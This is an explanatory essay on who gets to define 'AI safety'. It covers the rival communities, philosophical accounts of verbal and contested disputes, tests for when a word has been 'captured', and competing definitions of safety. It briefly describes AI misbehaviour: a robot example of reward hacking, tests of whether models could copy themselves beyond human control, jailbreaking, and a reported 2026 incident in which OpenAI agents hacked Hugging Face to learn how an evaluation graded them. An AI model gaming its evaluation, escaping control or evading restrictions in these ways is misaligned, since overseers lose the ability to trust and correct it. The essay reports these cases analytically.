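# Who owns the word "safety"? Contested terms in the debate over artificial intelligence

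## The groups that use these words, and why a name matters

"AI safety" usually means work to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The people who do that work and their critics disagree, among themselves and with each other, about which harms matter most. Much of the argument involves a few words of praise: safety, ethics, alignment, effective, flourishing. Hardly anyone opposes what these words stand for. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", in that everyone claims to support it but its meaning depends on the speaker. Some critics go further and complain that one community, whose main fear is human extinction, has taken the word "safety" for itself.

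In October 2026 the family-media nonprofit Common Sense Media rated OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The rating appeared in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), by the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute, which has "AI safety" in its name and tests products for children. The institute's staff tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised. But after the launch it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought warranted, and newly linked parent accounts received no alert when testers wrote about suicidal thoughts. Fried (2026) reported the result for Axios in *Not safe for kids*. OpenAI disputes the result and says the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common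 Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, instead examined whether models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model for programming, might soon automate AI research, or copy themselves and keep running outside human control. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step up from its predecessor on both counts, partly because it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of finishing software tasks of about two hours and 42 minutes.

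These two verdicts don't conflict, because they were about different products. But suppose both evaluators tested the same chatbot. One calls it safe after finding that it can't replicate itself or run a research lab, while the other calls it unsafe after finding that it overlooks signs that a fourteen-year-old is suicidal. They could accept all of each other's test results and still disagree about whether to call the chatbot "safe".

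### Who is in the argument

Existential risk, in this debate, means the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently powerless. The existential-risk community is the researchers, funders and campaigners who put that danger first. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the community to a 1990s mailing list called the Extropians, where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for reaching superhuman AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky later came to fear that outcome, and the blog and forum that followed, LessWrong, became the place to discuss it. Justen works for a journalism centre that receives money from the community's largest funder. The community has never had its own peer-reviewed conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that a lot of safety research first appears in preprints and blog posts.

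Much of the money came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. EA began with donations to help people in extreme poverty, which are still a core part of it. Over time its leading thinkers gave more moral weight to people not yet born, all of whose lives extinction would prevent. By 2019, Justen writes, they considered rogue AI the most pressing existential threat of the next century. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen puts its spending on the risks of advanced AI at more than $530 million since 2016. Not everyone in the existential-risk community is an effective altruist. Prominent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the cause in 2023, and Yudkowsky's circle and Open Philanthropy's have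 quarrelled for years.

The community's central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour or goals fit what people intend or value. Kaste (2025), reporting for NPR, described the worry as "keeping AI from outsmarting humans", which is one version of it. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) defines alignment as the degree to which a system does what we want, and adds that people disagree about what "what we want" means.

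The AI ethics community more often asks whose wants count. Its researchers and advocates worry about harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions about bail or hiring, mistreatment of data workers, and automated judgements that people cannot appeal. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) write in *AI Development for the Public Interest* that one early spur to this work was an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial disparities in software used for pretrial detention. The field has two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), and research centres such as the AI Now Institute. It developed in universities and inside the AI companies; Timnit Gebru, one of its leading figures, studied bias at Google until 2020. Bristow and colleagues note that some of its members also use "existential", but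 for threats to the existence of particular people or communities.

Safety engineers come from an older tradition. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* recalls that "AI safety" used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. These engineers worry about accidents, and their methods draw heavily on aerospace and control theory, the mathematics of keeping a moving system within bounds. Andrus and colleagues give the example of a car changing lanes. The software plans an assertive manoeuvre based on a prediction of what nearby drivers will do. A separate check calculates which dangerous positions the car could still reach, and takes over if the other drivers behave outside the expected range. Engineers in this group meet at robotics conferences and may have no view about superintelligence.

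Social networks employ their own "trust and safety" teams to write and enforce the rules against harassment, fraud and the exploitation of children. These teams are mostly concerned with what users do to one another. Chatbots brought much of that work into AI, and the failures in the ChatGPT assessment (missed signs of self-harm, a machine that talks like a friend) would look familiar to such a team. The old disputes over moderation also carried over. Fortune (2023) observed that Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen both link them to newer concerns about bias and hate speech in AI, but draw very different conclusions.

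Security specialists work on deliberate attacks and misuse, such as poisoning a model's training data or talking a chatbot out of its restrictions (jailbreaking), whereas safety in the narrow sense concerns unintended harm. They have a conference, SaTML (Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning). Researchers differ on whether to count them as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe AI security as a field related to AI safety that adapts its concerns to present-day systems, while Bristow and colleagues list security professionals as a separate camp.

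The companies that build the systems employ people from most of these groups, and many AI researchers overall. Justen reports that 71% of new AI PhDs go into industry and 20% into universities, whereas the split was about even in 2011. Anthropic began in 2021 when seven senior staff left OpenAI, reportedly over safety. Some in the existential-risk community see it as the cautious developer that can set a standard for the others, while others there call it hypocritical. Companies also have some influence over the people who evaluate their products. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from makers of some of the technologies it rates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence, and METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its findings on the coding model. Neither fact shows that an evaluation was wrong. Bristow and colleagues argue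 that companies can gain even from talk of extinction, since it makes their products sound powerful and may lead to rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

Those who favour faster development take that last suspicion furthest. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, formed on Twitter in late 2022, its name a play on effective altruism. Its supporters believe delay means fewer lives saved and fewer discoveries made, and they suspect that established firms use talk of safety to get regulations that protect them from start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, warned of a government-approved "cartel" of AI vendors. Fewer people call themselves e/acc now than in 2024. Justen thinks its outlook passed to what the guide calls the Tech Right, whose best-known figure in Washington is David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

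### More than two sides

The debate already had more than two sides in 2023, though press coverage often reduces it to a fight between "safety" and "ethics". Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) counted several groups within the technology industry alone, Fortune saw "at least three extremes", and *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three. The counts differ partly because the writers sort by different things. Andrus and colleagues sort technical fields by the harm they fear (extinction, inequity or accident), so they include roboticists, whom a guide to political groups leaves out. Bristow and colleagues add libertarians, the open-source community and what they call the majority world. They also list questions on which opinions don't follow camp lines, such as whether open models will pose a serious risk or whether the concentration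 of power in AI companies is undemocratic.

Politics has the clearest example of a group that doesn't fit on either a "safety" side or an "ethics" side. In July 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to pass a measure in Congress that would have punished states for regulating AI. Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and it failed by 99 votes to 1. Bannon's wing of the Republican party worries about jobs, children and religious values, and Justen treats it as a separate tribe.

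Still, "safety" and "ethics" are the two names that also refer to research fields, and it matters a good deal for researchers which field their work falls under.

### What follows from the name of a field

The name a group uses bears first on whom its members read. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it brought the two together. On their scales, 95.4% of the papers did little of either. Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics.

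Some of this is ordinary specialisation. A paper on noisy sensor data has no obvious reason to discuss bail decisions. The scores are also less precise than the decimal point suggests. When the researchers marked a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, and it rose after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own marks. But a gap of this size causes problems even if nobody intended it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in one field can "rediscover" ideas that the other already has, without citing or learning from it.

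Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields, so the connection depends on rather few people. The fields are probably less separate than these figures suggest. The study sorted papers by keywords, and of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched terms from both fields' lists. The study also left out preprints, which make up a good part of the safety literature.

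Both teams had to decide what belonged to each field before they could count anything. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted everything published at FAccT and AIES as ethics. Safety had no such venue, so they used an earlier collection of papers plus the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. By that rule, a study of how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers would count as ethics if it appeared at FAccT and as safety if one of the listed laboratories wrote it. Editors, reviewers and hiring committees make similar choices with more at stake. Sociologists call this boundary work, a group's efforts to decide who counts as a real member of a field or an expert in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the examples of deciding who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and which venues confer status.

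Names also affect funding. Open Philanthropy made its grants under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so someone who audits hiring software would have had to explain why that work belonged there. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers complain that existential risk draws funds and attention away from harms people already suffer. Some on the other side deny that there is any such imbalance. Much depends on whether the two fields compete for the same money. They do if a university has one post to fill in "responsible AI", but the ethics field loses nothing if a donor worried about extinction would otherwise have given to malaria nets.

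A name can also affect whom governments consult. An official who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe could ask METR or the Youth AI Safety Institute, and the answer would depend largely on which one the official chose. Critics in AI ethics say that the existential-risk community has been better at placing sympathetic people in influential positions and at framing how governments respond. Justen's history partly supports them, since organisations that had warned about advanced AI for years were ready when GPT-4 drew press attention in 2023. But it also reports that the ethics community inspired the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and that neither community held any power in Trump's White House, where both were frequent targets.

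## What it would mean for a word to be captured

Critics who say that the existential-risk community has taken the word "safety" are alleging capture, in which one group comes to control how institutions apply a widely valued word, so that others with a fair claim to it lose standing. Counting how often each group uses the word wouldn't settle whether this has happened. Philosophers and sociologists have studied similar quarrels over "culture", "torture" and "science" since at least the 1930s, and their work helps to distinguish capture from ordinary fights over words.

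### Arguments about words and arguments about the world

Some arguments disappear once people say what they mean. William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means, since he passes to its north, east, south and west but is never behind it. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the story in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) to introduce disputes that arise wholly because people disagree about what a word means.

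Chalmers' test for such disputes is the "method of elimination". The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if reasonable people who came to agree on whether it is true would then agree on the original question too. If the parties find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was verbal, unless the word is so basic that nobody can state the issue without it.

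The two imagined evaluators accept each other's test results but disagree about whether a chatbot is safe. Banned from using the word "safe", they still agree that the chatbot can't copy itself and that it overlooks signs that a teenager is suicidal. If they also agree on who should use it and what the company should fix first, they have nothing left to argue about. More likely, they will still disagree about something, such as whether the company should close it to under-18s tomorrow. Chalmers would then call their original dispute about whether the chatbot is safe partly verbal.

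A verbal dispute can still be worth having. Chalmers accepts that what ought to count as "torture" is a serious practical question, because the label affects how people regard an act. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), Plunkett and Sundell call an argument over how to use a word a "metalinguistic negotiation", and they think such arguments are widespread. For example, two cooks may agree about how a chili tastes but disagree about whether to call it "spicy", and in a kitchen that label helps decide whether anyone adds more chili powder.

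Their example of waterboarding has higher stakes. One speaker follows the United Nations and counts as torture any act that inflicts severe suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant body function. Each can be right about whether waterboarding is torture in their own sense of the word, but they still disagree about which sense should govern the treatment of prisoners.

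Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real disagreement about values. That seems right at least for AI. Two people could agree to use "safety" only for catastrophes and still disagree about how much a biased hiring system matters.

Charles Stevenson described one way of winning such an argument in 1938. In a "persuasive definition", a speaker gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but keeps its power to praise or blame. *Persuasive Definition*, an entry from the French national research organisation CNRS, gives Stevenson's example. One person says that a mutual friend lacks culture, because the friend has little education and makes few literary references. Another replies that the friend is imaginative and sensitive, and so has a deeper culture than many educated people. The second speaker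 still uses "culture" as praise, but for different qualities. Stevenson allowed that people may do this unconsciously, so one can say a word has been captured without claiming that anyone planned it.

CNRS fairly criticizes Stevenson for treating only the second speaker as trying to persuade, when the first also uses a definition, the traditional one, to shut the friend out. People who defend a word's older meaning also have something to gain.

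### Whether a contested word can have an owner

If several groups use a word of praise in different ways, one of them might be right. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) thought that for some words no argument could show which one. People who dispute whether a picture is a work of art, unlike those who dispute whether it is painted in oils, often disagree about what would settle the question. They can keep giving good reasons for their different standards indefinitely.

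Gallie illustrated this with an invented sport, a bit like skittles, that has no points or judges and in which the champions are whoever plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin, and each has supporters who call it the true champions. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest crowd. Supporters of the other teams may admit that it is the "effective" champion without accepting that it plays best.

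An essentially contested concept, on Gallie's account, has to meet these conditions:

- It praises some achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
- Circumstances can change what counts as the achievement, in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their standards.

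Gallie then considers a critic who says the teams are deluded and are really playing different games. He answers that they are playing the same game if each team's style descends from an exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that they all accept as showing how to play.

"Safety" in AI clearly meets the first few conditions. The last is doubtful, since most of the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected never refer to the other field. It is also doubtful that the two traditions share an exemplar. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the fear of extinction to the early days of cybernetics, when Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. It links the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to conventional safety science, which tries to keep risks in normal use below an acceptable level. If the two traditions have no common ancestor, Gallie's critic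 may have a point, and "AI safety" may be one name for two subjects.

### Drawing boundaries and sharing a word

Sociologists have paid more attention to what groups do with a disputed word. Gieryn (1983) coined the term "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. He noticed that philosophers could not agree on what separates science from everything else, while schools, funders and journal editors drew this line every day. Drawing such a line can help a profession expand into others' territory, shut out rivals who also claim the name, or protect itself from outside control.

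John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist, wanted to expand the authority of scientists. British clergymen led national prayers against cattle plague and cholera, and claimed some credit when a prince recovered from typhoid. Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients at one hospital and doctors would compare its death rates before and after. Nobody ran it, but the proposal implied that scientists should judge what cures disease.

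Groups can also share a word without agreeing on what it means. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum at Berkeley that depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and a wealthy patron. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites. The biologists' maps had the same outline, filled in with ecological "life zones". Star and Griesemer called things like this outline boundary objects, which are loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise. The museum also gave collectors a standard form for recording where and when they caught each animal, so people with no interest in evolutionary theory could supply data to the biologists who studied it.

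Wang argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, put civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under the same heading. But Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, complained that people who borrowed the idea of a boundary object had focused on flexible meaning and neglected the working arrangements around it. By that stricter standard, the executive order is weak evidence, because groups can appear in one document without working together. Judging by Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship, safety and ethics researchers work together fairly little.

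Star and Griesemer list the alternatives to boundary objects. One group can impose its own picture on the others, coerce them or silence them, or the enterprise can fragment. Capturing a word would be a case of imposition.

### Four conditions for capture

Someone who says that a group has captured a word is committed to four claims:

1. The word had a broader use, or a rival one, that was legitimate.
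2. One group's use now governs how institutions apply the word.
3. That group's position (its money, posts and access to officials) explains this better than the usefulness of its meaning does.
4. Others lose standing as a result.

Each of these is open to a serious objection.

On prior use, a defender can answer that "safety" is an old word but "AI safety" is a newer phrase, and that the people who made the phrase popular can hardly have stolen it. This is a good answer if their use came first. It is weaker if others were already using the phrase, as people who worked on self-driving cars were, according to ITPro Today, or if the new phrase changes what officials count as "safety". The accuser has to say which expression is in dispute and use it consistently.

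A group can use a word more than anyone else without controlling its meaning. In Gallie's example, the loudest crowd doesn't decide who the champions are, and a group that publishes the most papers on "safety" may decide nothing for anyone else. Better evidence of control would be decisions that depended on the word's meaning, such as a refused grant or a law that covers some harms and omits others. Printed definitions are weaker evidence, because the meaning people profess (the manifest concept, in Sally Haslanger's terms) can differ from the one that guides their choices (the operative concept). A foundation that uses "safety" as a heading for its own funding also controls very little unless others copy it. Whether the word has been captured could well vary from one institution to the next.

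The claim about position is the hardest to establish, because every science narrows ordinary words. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. Chalmers points out that Ishmael and the naturalist Linnaeus need not disagree about any biological fact. Biologists adopted Linnaeus's usage, and it would be odd to call that capture when the grouping is useful for studying animals. Authority can even settle a word fairly. Chalmers imagines people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet but accept the president of an astronomical society as the arbiter. They can resolve their disagreement by finding out who the president is and what the president says.

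Position and usefulness are also hard to separate, since useful ideas attract money and money gives people time to make their ideas useful. One sign of position is a boundary that moves with a group's interests. Gieryn found this in a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, written when officials wanted to restrict scientific publishing to keep technology from the Soviet Union. The report's panel separated basic university research from technology when arguing against restrictions, but stressed how much technology depends on basic research when arguing for more resources. Both claims can be true, as Gieryn says, but the panel used whichever one helped its case. If people adopt the narrower meaning when they gain nothing from doing so, that would be evidence for usefulness.

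Any definition leaves somebody out, and people can lose standing for other reasons, including weak work. They may also do fine under another name. Researchers who study bias, for example, can use "ethics", which has its own conferences and centres. To show that the word caused the loss, the accuser would ideally find that the same work fares worse under one label than under another. A funder could test this by sending reviewers proposals that differ only in their titles.

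### What looks like capture and isn't

Specialisation narrows a word for one group's work and costs outsiders little. Fishermen could go on calling whales fish.

Dilution happens when people stretch a word until it no longer picks out what its first users meant, so that nobody controls it. Gallie's own phrase, "essentially contested", is an example. Karklina (2022), writing about human dignity, quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's remark that Gallie's idea "has run wild". Karklina sees why people are tempted to apply the phrase to a vague term, since doing so excuses everyone from defining it. *Essentially contested concepts* (2025), a blog post, applies it to quarrels over who is really practising "Agile" software development.

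In co-option, outsiders borrow a word for its prestige, and the original users may keep full control of it in their own institutions. Gieryn cites Harry Braverman's view that Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" of factory workers was ideology presented as science. If so, Taylor gained some of the prestige of the word "scientific", but physicists still ran their own laboratories. Co-option becomes capture only if the borrowers end up deciding who else may use the word.

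Ordinary drift can change a word's meaning without any organised group. CNRS observes that dictionaries now give several meanings of "culture" and list the traditional one second, so Stevenson's second speaker was early in making a change that many people made.

### Trying the test on "science"

Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century had a dispute over the word "science" that looks a lot like capture. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that the bumps on a skull show how strong each faculty is. According to Gieryn, their leading Edinburgh advocates, Johann Spurzheim and George Combe, had popular reputations as legitimate scientists until at least 1820. Combe and the city's anatomists used the word differently. Combe thought science could guide religion and politics and could work with approximate judgements, and that ordinary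 people should be able to check its claims. The anatomists wanted to keep science out of religion and leave technical claims to trained experts.

The institutions came to follow the anatomists' use of the word. Combe failed to get the chair of Logic at Edinburgh University. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed their subject. The British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a phrenological section. Phrenologists lost standing, but not all of it. Combe successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programmes in prisons, on the theory that prisoners should train for work that suited their innate capacities.

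It is less clear whether the anatomists' position explains all this. They had plenty to protect, including their reputations, their share of university teaching and their peace with the Church. Physiological psychologists also took over some of the phrenologists' ideas without admitting Combe to the scientific community, which suggests that what counted as science depended partly on who was proposing it. But Combe's critics also had evidence. Combe believed that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe kept the claim, answering that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

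A meaning of "science" that makes people answer for failed predictions is useful to anyone who wants to know how the brain works, whatever their position. The anatomists' self-interest is real, but it probably isn't the better explanation, so the charge of capture fails on that condition. The charge would have been much stronger if Hamilton's measurements had supported Combe and the university and the learned societies had still kept him out.

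## Safety: the rival definitions and the argument over which to keep

Anyone who says that a group took a word has to show who used it before. The short history of the phrase "AI safety" supports the existential-risk community's claim to it more than the community's critics might expect.

### Where the phrase came from

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has the best-known claim to have coined "AI safety". According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), the term began in 2010 as shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", and Yampolskiy presented the idea at a peer-reviewed conference the next year. (The co-author, an "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) dates the coinage to 2011. The claim is Yampolskiy's own, but the 2016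 paper acknowledges that others may have used the phrase informally and notes that an engineering journal printed an article called "Safe AI—is this possible?" in 1995.

In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy argued that "machine ethics", the study of how machines could make moral decisions, was the wrong approach, and challenged researchers instead to build systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) covers only machines of roughly human ability or above, so its precautions are not meant for hiring software. One precaution it considers is locking the machine in sealed hardware and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cancer cures, each needing three years of work, could ask which to try first. A wrong answer would delay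 the cure by three years, and an answer that short leaves little room for a hidden message.

The phrase also had early ties to the existential-risk community. Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Yampolskiy was a fellow there in 2010, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Roman Yampolskiy*. When MIRI later interviewed Yampolskiy, the interviewer already used "AI safety" to name a goal and treated safety engineering as one way to reach it. People worried about superhuman machines therefore did more than anyone to spread the two-word phrase itself.

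Even so, Yampolskiy used the phrase for more than catastrophes. The 2016 paper lists past failures of AI, including photo software that labelled black people as gorillas, a biased program for predicting reoffending, and a fatal crash of a self-driving car. It treats them as warnings, though, and predicts that once machines have general intelligence, "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns."

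Four months earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had given the field a technical agenda that researchers could start on at once. The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic. Their subject was accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

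- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it turns off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may try out new ways of mopping, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
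- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues thought accidents could be discussed without bringing in superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios often made the discussion too speculative. They praised work on privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, but listed it near the end under "Related Problems in Safety". That heading treats fairness as part of safety, but many fairness problems fall outside their definition of an accident, so people on either side of the later argument can cite the paper.

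Historians of the field tend to make it sound more single-minded. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose worries *Concrete Problems* then made "operational". The paper keeps some distance from that circle, which it calls the "futurist community" and describes as having done little on modern machine learning. But its acknowledgements thank Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, all prominent in effective altruism. The paper looks like an attempt by people who knew both that circle and machine learning researchers to find problems that either group could work on.

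*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three problems from the original paper with real deployed systems to find what the framework didn't handle well. One limit is that the definition of an accident depends on what the designer wanted and expected, so it doesn't cover an employer who knowingly uses a hiring tool that marks down older applicants.

### Five meanings and four cases

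People use "safety" in at least five ways when they talk about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini name and define three of them in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). On the harm-reduction conception, which they call "The Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. On the catastrophic conception, the field is mainly or only about catastrophes from advanced future systems. On the engineering conception, a project belongs to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI: finding hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and reducing the total risk.

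Trust-and-safety teams at social networks use "safety" to mean protecting users from harmful content and from each other. Many computer scientists contrast safety with security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attack.

Here is how each meaning handles four kinds of failure:

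| Meaning of "safety" | A hiring tool is biased | A chatbot gives weapons advice | A self-driving car crashes | An AI agent escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | No | Only if the weapon could kill huge numbers | No | Yes |
| Engineering | If engineering methods apply | If engineering methods apply | Yes | Partly, since older methods have no close parallel |
| Harm-reduction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
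| Platform | Usually no | Yes | No | No |
| Unintended harm only | Yes, unless someone intended it | Depends on the user | Yes, unless someone hacked it | Yes, if nobody told it to |

The engineering row is awkward because that conception classifies research by its method, regardless of the harm it addresses. An audit that lists the ways a hiring tool can go wrong and estimates how often each one happens would count as safety research, but a philosopher's essay on why the tool's bias is unjust would not, even if it persuaded employers to drop the tool.

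Hiring software raises another difficulty, according to Deepak P. (2024) in *AI Safety*. It may reject an applicant for reasons that correlate with race, although nobody told it to consider race. The software may be doing what its makers specified, so this isn't obviously a bug, and no hacker is involved. Deepak P. classes it as a failure of alignment with public values. Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem, since they describe a medical AI with built-in biases as "unsafe" even if its data is secure against theft.

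Whether a chatbot's weapons advice is a safety problem or a security problem depends largely on who is asking. A chatbot that gives a chemistry student an unrequested recipe for nerve gas has a safety problem in the narrow sense. If a terrorist gets the recipe by tricking the chatbot out of its restrictions, Lin and colleagues would call that a security problem. Under the finer division used by Amodei and colleagues, the terrorist's conduct involves both "security", which concerns attacks on somebody's AI system, and "abuse", which concerns using an AI system to attack other people.

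### Why anyone separates safety from security

Lin and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she adds a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number doesn't match hers, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. This fails against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it and attaches a matching checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice has to calculate her number with a key that only she and Bob know. Bob gets the wrong message whether noise or Eve altered it, but a defence against noise doesn't work against someone who can adapt to it.

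A car, too, may drive perfectly in rain and still let a hacker take over the steering. Lin and colleagues want separate words for the two problems so that each gets the right tools. They accept that the problems overlap, since a hacker can cause the same crash that the safety team was trying to prevent. Official usage is often looser. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report*, a large review by scientists from many countries, counts malicious use as part of AI safety.

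AI agents that break out of their tests make the line between safety and security harder to draw. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Hugging Face had suffered a break-in, but no outsider had attacked OpenAI, so for OpenAI this was unintended behaviour and a safety failure. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community mostly saw a crisis of alignment, and they present their essay as a middle ground between that community and the cybersecurity community.

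*AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, describes the two groups as clashing over how to keep AI under control and over "who gets to decide whether it's safe". In September 2026 the security specialist Rob Lee complained that a briefing for US senators on the dangers of AI had included nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) wants the conversation to move from "Skynet versus curing cancer" to work that already needs doing.

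Some languages have one word for both safety and security. In German the word is *Sicherheit*, and engineers distinguish the two ideas with compounds such as *Betriebssicherheit* (operational safety) and *Informationssicherheit* (information security). Chinese *anquan* (安全) is just as broad. An editorial in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), sorts worries about AI *anquan* into two levels: the fear that AI will escape control, and the fear of disorder as AI agents enter daily life, with leaks of private information and unclear data ownership. The editorial warns that each level needs its own policies and that confusing them would hold AI back. Speakers with only one word can therefore still draw the distinctions they need, which makes it less likely that English speakers disagree about AI merely because their vocabulary is muddled.

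### The case for the broadest meaning

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think people should adopt the harm-reduction conception. They use conceptual engineering, which means asking what a word ought to mean, given what we want it for. They say they care about the label only because it affects research and policy.

They start by observing that many AI safety researchers would probably accept the harm-reduction conception if asked. In Haslanger's terms, it is roughly the manifest concept, the one people say they use. They cite the definition of accidents in *Concrete Problems*, a similar one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a Georgetown University think tank), and Wikipedia's, which covers "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences". Only Wikipedia's fully fits, because the other two are about unintended behaviour and so don't clearly cover a terrorist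 who uses a chatbot exactly as planned.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini next argue that the operative concept, the one people actually use, is narrower. Wikipedia's article also describes the field as "particularly concerned" with existential risks. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Some researchers use "AI safety" and "AGI safety" (artificial general intelligence) interchangeably. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say people often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to AI safety or outside it.

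This evidence is suggestive but too thin for the argument. Nearly all of it is mission statements and definitions rather than decisions, such as a workshop rejecting a good paper on privacy because it wasn't "safety". Someone can also think extinction is the most important problem in a field without thinking it is the only one, just as oncologists may worry most about the deadliest cancers and still count the others as oncology.

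Harding and Kirk-Giannini then name two purposes for a concept of AI safety. It should explain what unites the field's typical projects and help reduce the harm AI does.

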